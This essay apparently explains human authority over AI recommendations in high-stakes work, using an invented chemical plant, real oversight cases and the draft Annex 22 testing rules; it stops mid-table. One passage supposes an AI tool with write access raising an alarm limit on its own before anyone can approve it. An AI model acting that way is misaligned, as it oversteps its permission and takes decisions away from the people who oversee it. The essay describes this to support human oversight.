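# Human authority over AI recommendations in high-stakes decisions

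## Recommendation, decision and authorisation

AI tools now advise doctors on treatments, maintenance crews on which machines to stop, plant operators on process settings and programmers on changes to running software. In such work, a wrong choice can injure people or disable a system on which others depend. Organisations usually respond to that risk by requiring an authorised person, such as a doctor or engineer, to approve or reject the tool's recommendation. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's text, also requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard its output. The value of human approval remains in dispute, because someone can formally have the final say but play almost no part in the choice.

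People don't clearly distinguish advice, decisions and permission in everyday speech, so the terms used in this dispute need fixed definitions. A *recommendation* is an output that proposes an action and has no effect until someone or something authorises that action. *Authorisation* is the act by which a person or body entitled to do so allows a proposed action to go ahead.

### An invented example: four pumps

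This example uses a hypothetical chemical plant with four cooling-water pumps, three running and one on standby. Without cooling water, a reaction vessel overheats. A sensor on each pump measures vibration, which rises as a bearing wears, and the plant's engineers have set an alarm limit of 7 millimetres per second. An AI tool reads the sensors and recommends "continue", "replace the bearing" or "raise the alarm limit".

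"Continue" leaves everything as it is. "Replace the bearing" changes one component for another of the same kind, and the rest of the plant works as before. "Raise the alarm limit" changes the system, because everyone and everything that acts on the alarm will then respond differently to the same reading. There may be good reasons to do this, such as a long run of false alarms. Plants normally put such a change through *change control*, the procedure for proposing, assessing, approving, carrying out and checking changes to a system.

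An engineer at this plant who says that something is "out of specification" could mean that a reading is beyond a component's permitted limit, which is a *limit breach*, or that a case is outside the tool's *specified range*, which is the set of inputs, equipment, people and conditions for which its makers specified and tested it. If pump 2 reads 9 millimetres per second, that is a limit breach. But the makers tested the tool on many worn bearings in pumps of this model, so pump 2 is also an *in-range case*, the kind for which the plant bought the tool.

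The sensor on pump 3 has worked loose. It reads 1 millimetre per second, well under the limit, and the tool outputs "continue". This is still an *out-of-specification case*, one outside the tool's specified range, because nobody tested the tool on readings from a loose sensor. An unfamiliar make of pump would be another, whatever its reading. From here on, "out of specification" refers only to the tool's range, and "limit breach" to the component's limit.

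Ideally, a tool responds to an out-of-specification case with *abstention*, which means it makes no recommendation and passes the case to a person. But the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a system may detect high uncertainty and still continue if it has no built-in way to hand over to a person. The loose sensor on pump 3 might not even register as uncertainty, since a low, steady reading looks like one from a healthy pump.

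### From reading to action

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that designers can automate four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. They wanted to help designers choose what to automate and how far. Questions of authority need a finer division, because several people may be involved between selecting an action and implementing it. For the worn bearing on pump 2, the steps could be as follows.

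| Step | What happens on pump 2 | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The bearing will probably fail within ten days | The tool |
| Recommendation | "Replace the bearing" | The tool |
| Decision | Replace it on Thursday, with the standby pump running | The maintenance engineer |
| Authorisation | A signature on the work permit | The shift supervisor |
| Execution | The new bearing goes in | The fitter |
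| Check | A handheld meter confirms that vibration has fallen | A technician who did not do the work |

A recommendation can be wrong even when the prediction behind it is right. The ten-day estimate may be good, but if the plant shuts down for maintenance in six days, there is little reason to open the pump on Thursday. A recommendation combines a prediction with a view about costs and priorities, and the engineer may know things about the costs that the tool wasn't given.

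The same person often makes a decision and authorises it, as when a doctor chooses a drug and signs the prescription, but some organisations deliberately separate the two roles. Amazon has reportedly said that junior and mid-level software engineers need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes, according to a Financial Times column that The Straits Times carried as *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. These engineers still decide what to propose, but the more senior engineer authorises it.

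An old scale of human-machine interaction by Sheridan and Verplank shows why the authorisation step matters. In the revised version on PetroWiki, a petroleum engineering reference site, the computer at one level chooses an action and performs it if a human approves. One level up, it performs the action unless a human disapproves. At the level above that, it acts and then informs the human. The prediction and the chosen action could be identical at all three levels. But when the computer acts unless a human disapproves, silence counts as consent. If it proposes raising an alarm limit while the supervisor is on the telephone and does not respond, it raises the limit.

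### How a recommendation becomes the decision

An AI recommendation may determine the decision even where the rules require a human signature. The EDPS calls this "quasi-automation", a term from Wagner. A human formally decides but accepts the output mainly because an automated system produced it, so the process works much like a fully automated one. The EDPS gives the example of the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to classify suspects as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool.

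One reason is *automation bias*, the psychological tendency to accept automated advice, or overlook what it omits, despite contrary evidence. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, an engineer follows a tool's recommendation to replace a healthy pump's bearing, although a handheld meter shows nothing unusual. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no advice prompted it, as when an operator hears pump 3 grinding but walks past because the screen shows "continue". Experiments have found automation bias among radiologists and other professionals, and experience does not reliably protect against it.

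The other reason is organisational. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with its own level of support. Client advisers had the authority to override it, but according to the EDPS they had excessive workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. In the Australian debt-recovery scheme known as Robodebt, staff processed notices without proper review under targets that rewarded volume. These advisers and officials may have had sound doubts, but they had little time or backing to act on them.

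The EDPS uses these cases from public administration as illustrations, so they show that the problem occurs but give little evidence of how often. A plant where any fitter can stop a dangerous job may do better than a benefits office, but the same pressures could easily arise there. A supervisor who rejects a recommendation to "continue" stops the machine, and if the bearing turns out to be sound, production has been lost for nothing. The EDPS identifies the fear that the system may later prove right as one reason operators do not override it.

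*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the conditions that enable a person to refuse an AI recommendation into the overseer's capability (authority, skill, willingness, a correct picture of the situation, coordination with others) and the feasibility of intervening at that moment. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns similar conditions into things an organisation can inspect. Under the checklist, the task description should state that the operator may override the system. Operators should also have the authority to halt the whole system ("stop-the-line" authority) without risk of reprisal. Each shift's workload should be capped, and high-stakes decisions should have more than one reviewer, with a set procedure for disagreements.

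A second reviewer helps less than one might think if both reviewers start by reading the tool's output. The plant needs *independent judgement* from them, meaning judgement whose errors do not follow from the tool's errors. One engineer who listens to pump 3 before looking at the screen comes closer to this than two engineers who look at the screen together.

Without these conditions, the signature can itself do harm. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the agency to do it. Madeleine Clare Elish, quoted in The Straits Times column, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame when the larger system fails. Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS advises presuming automation and overseeing the tool as though it were acting on its own.

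The approval rate alone cannot show whether a supervisor is deciding. If a tool's recommendations are nearly always right, a careful supervisor will nearly always agree with them, and the record of approvals will look the same as a careless supervisor's. To tell the two apart, someone has to observe what happens when the tool is wrong. A *joint test* does this by measuring the decisions of people using the tool, including in cases that the tool gets wrong.

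### Approval in advance, and no approval

A *self-authorising recommendation* takes effect because the tool issued it, without even formal approval from outside the tool. Suppose the tool at the pump station has write access to the control software. It outputs "raise the alarm limit", and a second later the limit is 10. Strictly speaking, this is no longer a recommendation, since it took effect before anyone could decide on it. It is still called one because the same output at another plant would need an engineer's approval before taking effect.

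A *pre-authorised action* also goes ahead without anyone approving the individual case, but people have approved that class of action in advance, within stated limits. For example, the plant's engineers might specify in writing that the tool may switch to the standby pump, at most once a shift, if the running pump's vibration stays above 7 millimetres per second for thirty seconds and the standby is ready. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) considers a military version, in which people authorise the future actions of autonomous weapons through a contract drawn up beforehand, because the action may come too fast for a decision in real time.

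Even if a manager who bought the tool and gave it write access thereby approved in advance everything it would do, that approval differs from the written rule for the standby pump. It named no class of action and set no limits, so nobody could use it to show that a particular action went too far. Under the pump rule, a second switch in one shift is plainly a violation. However, if the engineers tied that rule to "the alarm limit" instead of a fixed figure, the tool could change the conditions for switching pumps by raising the limit to 10, and nobody would have approved the new conditions.

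Much of the literature describes these arrangements with three phrases, which the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), a self-assessment tool from advisers to the European Commission, defines in roughly this way:

- *Human in the loop*: a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
- *Human on the loop*: a person can intervene while the system is being designed and can monitor it in operation.
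- *Human in command*: people oversee the system's activity as a whole and decide when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all.

Sources use the terms for human oversight differently. For datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal, a human in the loop must validate or correct each proposal before anything happens, so being able to intervene is not enough. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI recommendation in a clinical trial as an example of human in command. The wording can matter a great deal. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) notes that US nuclear policy bars agencies from using AI intended to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to the President's decisions on nuclear weapons.

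It is usually clearer to ask who authorises what, and when, because different forms of human authority can apply at one plant at the same time. At a pump station, a supervisor could sign every bearing job (in the loop) while watching a screen on which an AI tool switches pumps under a written rule (on the loop), and the plant manager could withdraw the tool altogether (in command).

### What makes a decision high-stakes

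How much approval a decision needs depends on what is at stake, and four considerations matter most. The first is severity, meaning how bad the worst plausible outcome would be. Severity cannot be judged from a tool's accuracy. datos.gob.es notes that when a model is right 99 per cent of the time, the remaining 1 per cent may contain a few errors with unacceptable consequences. For pump 3, the recommendation to continue is the dangerous one, because the bearing may seize while the pump is running.

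The next consideration is reversibility, since reversing an action may not reverse its consequences. An engineer can put the alarm limit back to 7 in a minute, but that does nothing for a bearing that has meanwhile run at 9 for three weeks. Likewise, a doctor can stop a drug the next day without undoing the damage from the first dose.

A short deadline raises the stakes because it leaves little chance to notice a mistake, but it also makes human approval less valuable. According to guidance from the University of York, people can override a recommendation only where they have the time, knowledge and skills to do so. If the vessel overheats within two minutes of losing its cooling water, requiring the supervisor to approve each switch to the standby pump could itself cause an accident. A proposal to raise the alarm limit, however, can nearly always wait until morning, which leaves the supervisor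 time to review it.

Finally, it matters who bears the harm. The supervisor who accepts "continue" sits in a control room, while the people most exposed are the fitters beside the vessel and perhaps the families living downwind, none of whom had a say. A patient who understands a treatment's risks can accept them for herself, but the supervisor has no right to accept a risk on the fitters' behalf. This is a reason to ask for at least one other person's approval, even when the supervisor is competent and has plenty of time.

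## Testing the tool inside its specified range

Before an organisation asks a supervisor to judge a tool's recommendations, it should know how often they are right in the cases for which it bought the tool. Medicines regulators have drafted a procedure for measuring this in *Annex 22*, a six-page document on AI from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), whose members include regulators from well beyond the EU. The regulators opened a consultation on the draft in July 2025. It would join the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards that factories must meet when they make medicines. The draft applies to models that learned from data and that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Cooling-water pumps at a chemical plant fall outside it, but most of the procedure would work there too.

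### Deciding in advance what counts as a pass

The manufacturer starts by describing the model's intended use: the task, the process around it and the data it will receive, with "all common and rare variations". The description also covers the model's limitations and any erroneous or biased inputs it might receive. A process expert is responsible for the description, which must be approved before acceptance testing starts. At the pump station, the common inputs would be readings from the tested pump model at normal speed, in summer and winter. The rare ones might include readings from a restart after a long shutdown, or from a pump drawing in air along with the water. The list of erroneous inputs should include readings from the loose sensor on pump 3 even if the tool can't handle them, because without such a list nobody can later tell where the specified range ended.

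The manufacturer then divides the inputs into subgroups, for instance by site, equipment, material, type of defect or the output itself ("accept" or "reject"), because a good average can hide poor results in one subgroup. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, by the consultant Sachin Bhandari in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of deviations, which are departures from procedure in a factory. Each rating looked reasonable, and quality staff approved it. But a comparison of several months of ratings by site showed that one site's deviations had always been rated low or medium, though some were in fact high-risk. That site did packaging, but the model had learned from a site that made sterile products, so it relied on words such as "sterile" that were missing from the packaging site's deviations. This is one consultant's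 account of an unnamed client, without figures. No reviewer could have spotted the pattern in a single rating, but a test that treated each site as a subgroup would probably have exposed it before anyone used the tool there.

The process expert also defines the acceptance criteria, which are the scores the model has to reach and can differ between subgroups. The draft requires these criteria, too, to be approved before testing, because people who have seen a disappointing score can usually think of an argument for accepting it. For example, a plant that had meant to require 95 per cent might see a score of 92 and argue that it is acceptable because the old alarm was no better.

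Under a clause headed "No decrease", a manufacturer can't set the criteria below what the existing process already achieves. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, objects that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they want to automate. He cites no survey, but the claim is plausible. Plant managers, for example, know which pumps broke down but rarely know how many worn bearings their technicians passed as sound.

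Even a measured baseline may not show whether the tool is good enough, because the tool may do better than the technicians on one measure and worse on another. Suppose technicians with handheld meters catch 90 per cent of faulty bearings and wrongly condemn 1 per cent of sound ones, while the tool catches 95 per cent and wrongly condemns 3 per cent. The plant must either require the tool to match the technicians on both measures or state before the test how many needless replacements it would accept for each extra fault caught.

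### Keeping the test data away from the developers

A model can score well on examples it has already seen without having learned anything that applies to new ones. PIC/S therefore offers manufacturers two ways to keep test data independent. They can collect it after training and validation have finished, or split it off before training starts. If they split it off, the people who develop the model must never have had access to it. Access controls protect the test set, a log shows who opened or changed it, and no copies exist elsewhere. In an organisation too small to separate its staff, someone who may have seen the test data can work on the model only alongside a colleague who hasn't.

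The manufacturer also records how many times it has used each set of test data. This matters because developers who test, adjust and test again on the same cases gradually fit the model to those cases, even if they see only the score.

Splitting the data at random may not be enough. If pump 2's Monday readings go into training and its Tuesday readings into the test, the tool may do well because it has learned pump 2's peculiarities. Under PIC/S's draft, physical objects used in the final test should not have been used in training or validation, unless the features are independent. For the plant, this means reserving all the readings from some pumps for the final test.

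Someone also has to establish the right answer for every test case. PIC/S suggests independent verification by several experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests. The best evidence of a bearing's condition comes from opening the pump, but fitters normally open only pumps that somebody already suspects. If the testers count every unopened pump as sound, they will miss some worn bearings, and when the tool correctly flags one of these, they will record a false alarm. The plant could reduce this error by opening a random sample of the pumps that nobody suspects.

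During the test, the team follows a plan approved beforehand. It must document, investigate and justify any departure from the plan, any failure to meet the criteria and any test data it left out. A broken cable may not justify dropping forty readings, because cables will also break once the tool is in use. Before approving the results, reviewers also examine which features of the data drove the outputs. They might find, for example, that the tool recommends replacement whenever the data come from one brand of sensor, because the plant had fitted that brand to its oldest pumps.

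The draft allows a manufacturer to test a model less thoroughly if a human operator makes the final decision. In that case, the description of intended use should set out the operator's responsibility, and the manufacturer should monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. This is reasonable if the operator catches the errors that fuller testing would have found, but only a test with users can show whether they do.

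### The exclusion of generative AI

PIC/S's draft covers only *static* models, which do not learn during use, and *deterministic* ones, which give identical outputs for identical inputs. It excludes generative AI and large language models, which it says "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Manufacturers may still use them for non-critical work, with qualified staff responsible for checking that the outputs are suitable.

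Drapeau argues that varying outputs are a weak reason for exclusion, since the industry already validates biological assays whose results vary. That seems right, because a tester can run each case fifty times and count the failures, and a deterministic tool that gets a case wrong will get it wrong every time. He considers two other problems more serious. A manufacturer cannot inspect the data on which an outside company trained its language model, so it cannot show that the data excluded the test cases or documents much like them. The outside company may also change the model after the test, and then the results describe a model that the manufacturer no longer uses.

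A manufacturer can reduce both problems. Testing on records created after training ended helps a lot, because those records cannot have been in the training data, although they may still resemble older documents that were. A manufacturer that runs its own fixed copy of a model also doesn't depend on a vendor's update schedule. The case for excluding hosted models that can change without notice is therefore much stronger than the case for excluding all generative AI.

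Regulators spent much of 2026 reconsidering the exclusion. By February, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had received about 1,300 comments on the draft, which its inspectors' working group wrote with PIC/S. At a meeting that month, industry associations asked regulators to allow generative AI in critical applications under "a robust risk-based framework", but the regulators took no position (EMA, 2026). *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports that the working group's chair, Brendan Cuddy, told a conference in April that the review of comments was complete. Opposition to a categorical ban was one of the main themes. Cuddy then explained in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026) that the drafters had to decide whether to stop classifying models as deterministic or probabilistic and instead consider a model's impact and how far manufacturers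 can reduce its risks.

The agency asked outside experts about this at a workshop on 30 June and 1 July. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions, including what evidence would show that technical safeguards work and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be sufficient.

The timetable has slipped a little. In February the agency expected to publish the final document by the end of 2026. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of the year for sending a final text to the European Commission, and EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) from a June meeting put publication in early 2027. On 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online, Annex 22 was still a consultation draft, so the exclusion may still change and does not bind manufacturers.

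### Ten thousand pump readings

Suppose the plant's owner has prepared its test this way and runs the tool on 10,000 cases, each a week of readings from one pump. The bearing is faulty in 2 per cent of cases. The tool's *sensitivity*, the share of faulty bearings for which it recommends replacement, is 95 per cent. Its *specificity*, the share of sound bearings for which it recommends continuing, is 97 per cent.

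| | Bearing faulty | Bearing sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Replace the bearing" | 190 | 294 | 484 |
| "Continue" | 10 | 9,506 | 9,516 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The tool catches 190 faults, misses 10 and raises 294 false alarms, so about 39 per cent of its 484 replacement recommendations are correct. The share is this low because there are 49 sound bearings for every faulty one, and a 3 per cent error rate among the sound bearings produces more replacement recommendations than all the faults do. This surprises many people, because both headline figures are 95 per cent or higher. Recommendations to continue are much more reliable. About one in 950 is wrong, although each of those ten errors leaves a faulty pump running.

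Overall accuracy is nearly useless here. The tool is right in about 97 per cent of cases, but a tool that printed "continue" every time would be right in 98 per cent without ever finding a fault.

Whether 39 per cent is good enough depends on the consequences of missed faults and needless replacements. On the same 10,000 cases, the technicians with their handheld meters would have found 180 faults and condemned 98 sound bearings. The tool finds ten more faults and causes 196 more needless replacements, about 20 for each extra fault. If a standby pump is ready and a reaction vessel could overheat, the owner may well accept the extra replacements. But needless work is also risky, because a fitter who opens a sound pump can leave it worse.

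These figures mean little unless the test set contains both acceptable readings and limit breaches. A tool that always prints "continue" gets a perfect score if the set has only acceptable readings from sound pumps, as does a tool that always prints "replace the bearing" if the set has only limit breaches from worn bearings. If every faulty bearing in the set reads above 7 millimetres per second and every sound one below it, a tool that merely compares the reading with the alarm limit will pass, and the plant already has an alarm that does that. The set therefore also needs cases where an AI tool could be more useful than the alarm, such as worn bearings that still read 5 and sound pumps that read 8 because of a harmless, brief disturbance in the water supply.

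Since faults are rare, testers may want to add extra faulty cases to the set. That gives a better estimate of sensitivity, but it distorts the share of replacement recommendations that are correct. If half of the 10,000 bearings had been faulty, the same tool would have made 4,750 correct replacement recommendations and 150 wrong ones, a success rate of 97 per cent. The supervisor at the plant would still find that only 39 per cent were correct. To get from the test to the plant, one needs the share of faulty bearings in real use, *p*:

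share correct = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

If better maintenance reduced *p* from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the share correct would fall to 14 per cent, even though the tool had not changed.

### When the test finds no failures

If a tool's sensitivity is measured at 95 per cent on 200 faulty bearings, its true sensitivity could plausibly lie between 91 and 97 per cent. Acceptance criteria should therefore state whether the measured score or the lower end of that range has to reach the threshold, because a tool can easily meet the first requirement without meeting the second.

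The uncertainty is easiest to overlook when a test finds no failures. If a tool fails in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance that it gets through *n* independent cases without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5 per cent, since a tool with any higher failure rate would pass all *n* cases less than one time in twenty. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

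With 3,000 cases and no failures, the failure rate is probably below one in a thousand. But suppose that only 30 of the 200 faulty bearings were in pumps restarting after a long shutdown, and that the tool caught all 30. The bound for this subgroup is 3/30, or 10 per cent (9.5 if calculated exactly). A tool that misses nearly one such fault in ten could still catch all 30. To bring the bound down to 1 per cent, the testers would need 300 of these faults, which means collecting 100,000 cases if the faults turn up at the same rate as before.

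Under PIC/S's draft, every subgroup should be "sufficient in size" for adequate statistical confidence, but the draft does not give a number. The plant can calculate one from the 3/*n* bound once it decides what failure rate is acceptable. If it cannot collect that many cases, it could create some on a test rig by deliberately fitting worn bearings, or it could remove that subgroup from the specified range and have technicians inspect those pumps.

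The bound holds only for independent cases. Testers learn little more from 300 readings of one worn bearing on one afternoon than from a single reading, because a condition that causes one error will probably keep causing it all afternoon. Discarding a case can also spoil the result. With one failure in 300, the upper bound is about 1.6 per cent. If the team drops that failure as a measurement error, the bound goes back to 1 per cent. The draft's demand for a full justification of every exclusion is reasonable, because a single exclusion can decide the outcome of a test for rare failures.

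### Testing advice to change something

So far, each recommendation has depended on whether the bearing was faulty, which someone could check. The metrics that PIC/S gives as examples, such as sensitivity and specificity, suit models of this kind. A recommendation to raise the alarm limit is harder to test, because that requires comparing the outcomes at the old and new limits, and the records show only the outcome at the limit the engineers chose. If they left the limit at 7 and the pump ran well, nobody learns how it would have run at 10. Doctors have the same problem with treatments, since a patient's notes cannot show how she would have responded to a drug she didn't receive.

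Statisticians have a partial remedy called *off-policy evaluation*. A policy here is a rule for choosing actions, and the method estimates the results of one policy (the tool's) from records made under another (the engineers'). Its basic formula is the importance-weighting estimator:

*V* = (1/*n*) × Σ [π(*aᵢ* | *xᵢ*) ÷ μ(*aᵢ* | *xᵢ*)] × *rᵢ*

For each recorded case *i*, *xᵢ* is the circumstances, *aᵢ* is the action the engineers took and *rᵢ* is the outcome, for example 1 if the bearing was damaged within three months and 0 if not. μ is the probability that the engineers would take that action in those circumstances, and π is the probability that the tool would recommend it. The sum runs over all *n* cases, and *V* estimates what the average outcome would have been if everyone had followed the tool.

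If the tool always gives the same recommendation in the same circumstances, π is either 1 or 0. Cases in which the engineers did what the tool would recommend get a weight of 1/μ, and all others get a weight of 0. Suppose the company has records of 1,000 pumps with repeated false alarms. The tool would raise the limit on all of them, but the engineers raised it on only 5 per cent. Each of those cases gets a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, because it represents itself and 19 others in which the engineers left the limit alone.

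The weighting corrects for the engineers' habits on average, but it makes the estimate very unsteady because only about 50 of the 1,000 records count. If one of those 50 pumps was damaged, the estimated damage rate is 20/1,000, or 2 per cent. A second damaged pump would raise it to 4 per cent. If the true rate is 2 per cent, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate) is about 2 percentage points. It would have been about 0.4 percentage points if the engineers had raised the limit on all 1,000 pumps. If none of the 50 pumps was damaged, the estimate would be zero, but the 3/*n* bound would still allow a rate of up to 6 per cent.

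Analysts sometimes cap the weights to make an estimate less erratic. A cap of 10 would do that here, but it would also halve the estimated damage rate, and underestimating damage is dangerous. Analysts can also combine the weights with a model that predicts outcomes. With enough data, this "doubly robust" method gives the right answer if either the model or the estimated probabilities are correct. But both may be poor for a change that engineers have rarely made.

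No amount of data helps if the engineers never took the recommended action, because μ is then zero and there are no cases to weight. The estimate can also be wrong if the engineers acted for reasons that the records leave out. Suppose they raised the limit only on pumps that they had listened to and found healthy, and nobody wrote that down. Those pumps would do well afterwards, and the calculation would overestimate how well a tool would do if it raised the limit on every pump, healthy or not. Neither the size of the dataset nor the standard error would reveal this.

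A tool can improve on current practice mainly by departing from what the engineers have always done, but the estimate is worst where it departs furthest. When the tool agrees with the engineers, the weights are close to 1 and the estimate is fairly good, but the tool adds little.

### Silent trials

In a *silent trial*, the tool runs on live data and stores its recommendations, but decision-makers do not see them. Engineers work as usual, and the testers later compare the recommendations with what happened. The test data are newer than the model, so the developers cannot have trained on them. The inputs also arrive as they will in real use, with late readings and missing values that someone may have cleaned up in the historical records. Faults occur at the plant's own rate, so the testers can count how many replacement recommendations are correct without adjusting for a different fault rate.

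A silent trial, in which engineers don't see the tool's output, also provides evidence that is harder to get after launch. The engineers' actions don't depend on the tool's recommendations, so many of the bearings it would have replaced stay in service, and people can observe whether they fail. Once engineers see "replace the bearing" and comply, nobody can observe whether the bearing would have failed, and the fitters have to examine the old part to find out whether the tool was right.

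Rare faults make such trials slow. With four pumps and one case per pump per week, the plant collects 208 cases a year, about four of them faulty, so it would take about 72 years to collect 300 faulty cases. A company with 400 such pumps would need about nine months if its sites are similar enough to pool their data. Even then, a bearing that stays worn for three weeks produces three cases that are not independent. In practice, a company would probably use historical records and a test rig to measure performance on rare faults, and a silent trial to check that the tool behaves the same way on live data.

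Somebody should also decide beforehand what happens if the silent tool appears to detect something dangerous. Letting a vessel overheat to avoid interfering with a trial would be hard to defend. An engineer outside the operating team could read the output and warn the supervisor when a serious fault seems likely. The testers would then record the warning as a deviation from the plan and analyse that case separately.

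Testers learn less from a silent trial when the tool recommends a change. They learn how often the tool would have raised an alarm limit that the engineers left alone, but not what the higher limit would have done. They can ask the engineers to write down their reasons at the time, which makes a later off-policy estimate more trustworthy. But someone eventually has to make the change to learn its effect. The company could pick pumps for which its engineers consider either limit acceptable, and raise the limit on a randomly chosen half of them. The engineers' private reasons then don't affect which of these pumps get the higher limit, and each raised limit has a weight of 2 in the estimate instead of 20.

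## Testing the tool outside its specified range

A silent trial tests a tool only under conditions that occur during the trial. Nine months may pass without a sensor working loose or anyone installing an unfamiliar make of pump. Testers therefore have to create most out-of-specification cases themselves or collect them from elsewhere. They also have to judge the results differently, because in these cases the correct result is usually no recommendation.

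### Five kinds of case

| Kind of case | At the pump station | What the tool should do | How testers build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible or missing input | A vibration of −3, or no reading for an hour | Abstain, and leave the ordinary alarm in charge | Boundary values, deleted readings |
| Faulty sensor | The loose sensor on pump 3 | Abstain and flag the sensor | Fault injection |
| Unfamiliar equipment or patients | A new make of pump | Abstain until someone has tested it on that make | Data from another site |
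| Rare combination of normal values | Low power, open valve, cool bearing | Flag the case for a person | Scenarios from a hazard analysis |
| Recommendation beyond a permitted limit | "Raise the alarm limit to 15" | Block it, keep the old setting and flag it | Hazard analysis, false outputs fed to the block |

To check how a tool handles impossible readings, testers enter *boundary values*, which lie just inside and just outside each limit, and confirm that the tool's behaviour changes at the limit. The dialysis software in *Construction of a hemodialysis quality assessment and feedback mechanism* (2026) discards oxygen saturations above 100 per cent and body temperatures below 30 or above 43 °C, and treats them as missing. A saturation of 104 per cent is certainly an error, but a patient at 29 °C may really be that cold and in great danger. Showing such a reading to a person is safer than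 deleting it silently.

Missing values are harder to notice, because software often fills them in before the tool runs. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wu and colleagues filled each gap with the patient's last recorded value or, if there was none, with the median of the training patients. A patient who has had no blood tests then looks like an average patient, and nothing in the tool's input signals that it should abstain unless the input includes a record of which values were measured. Wu and colleagues provided such a record, at least to the part of their system that predicts a patient's response. Testers can delete values from complete cases, one at a time and then in groups, and note when the tool stops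 giving recommendations.

A faulty sensor often produces a plausible number, so limits on single readings won't catch it. Testers can simulate such faults through *fault injection*, which means deliberately corrupting good data or equipment. They can freeze a reading, let it drift, add noise or swap the cables of two pumps. To imitate pump 3, they could take recordings from bearings that fitters found worn and divide every value by nine, so that 9 millimetres per second becomes 1. They know the bearings are worn, so any recommendation to continue is an error. But if the corrupted signal looks exactly like a healthy pump's, the tool could not have detected the fault without a second source of information, such as the bearing's temperature.

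The best test cases for unfamiliar equipment or patients usually come from another site. According to a 2025 review, *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, independent testers found that a widely used sepsis warning model from the company Epic caught only 33 per cent of cases, and only 12 per cent of its alarms were correct. A new site may also fail to record the data the tool needs. Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues examined whether the AI Clinician, which recommends drug doses for sepsis patients in intensive care, could work in emergency departments (*Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, 2025). Fewer than 1 per cent of the patients had complete data by the sixth hour, according to the survey *Beyond Prediction* (2025). If the tool abstained whenever an input was missing, it would be safe but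 useless, because it would abstain on nearly everyone. A hospital should find this out before paying for the tool.

Checks on single values miss all rare combinations of individually normal values. Low pump power is normal, and so is an open outlet valve, but together they may mean the pump is spinning without moving water. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and each input's value can vary, so nobody can test every combination. A *hazard analysis* narrows the search by starting from a harm, such as an overheated vessel, and working back to the circumstances that could lead to it.

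*The RISE Tool* describes how NHS England's data scientists tried a version of this on pictures of animals. Their image classifier sorted pictures into cats, dogs and wildlife, and was right on 99.8 per cent of 1,467 ordinary test images. A colleague then listed 14 risky scenarios and a language model generated 59 more. The team kept 20 of these and used an image generator to illustrate them. The classifier got a cat with a tennis ball wrong and labelled some pictures with no animal in them as dogs. It could not have abstained, because it had no category for "none of these". The trial was small and involved no medical images, but it shows that a score of 99.8 per cent on ordinary images reveals little about performance on unusual ones.

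A tool can recommend exceeding a permitted limit even when the case is within its specified range. The simplest protection is a fixed rule outside the tool that checks each recommendation and blocks any that exceed the limit. Testers should look for inputs that push the tool towards the limit, but they should also bypass the tool and feed a prohibited recommendation, such as "raise the alarm limit to 15", directly to the rule. Otherwise, a faulty rule could go unnoticed because the tool never exceeded the limit during testing.

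### Hazard tests on the AI Clinician

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues assessed the safety of the AI Clinician, which some of them had helped to build four years earlier. Its developers had divided the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston into four-hour blocks (*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 2023). For each block, the tool assigns the patient to one of 750 states and suggests doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. It learned these doses by reinforcement learning, which looks for the actions with the highest expected total reward. The reward was positive if the patient survived for 90 days and negative if the patient died.

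Doctors do not agree on the best doses in sepsis, and the team had no accurate simulator for testing dangerous ones. The team therefore used expert clinical advice and the literature to define four decisions that nearly always look wrong, giving too much or too little of each drug. In the table, MAP is mean arterial pressure and CVP is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, a rough guide to how much fluid is in circulation. Both are in millimetres of mercury.

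| Hazard | Patient's condition | Unsafe dose | Data points with this condition | Clinicians gave the unsafe dose |
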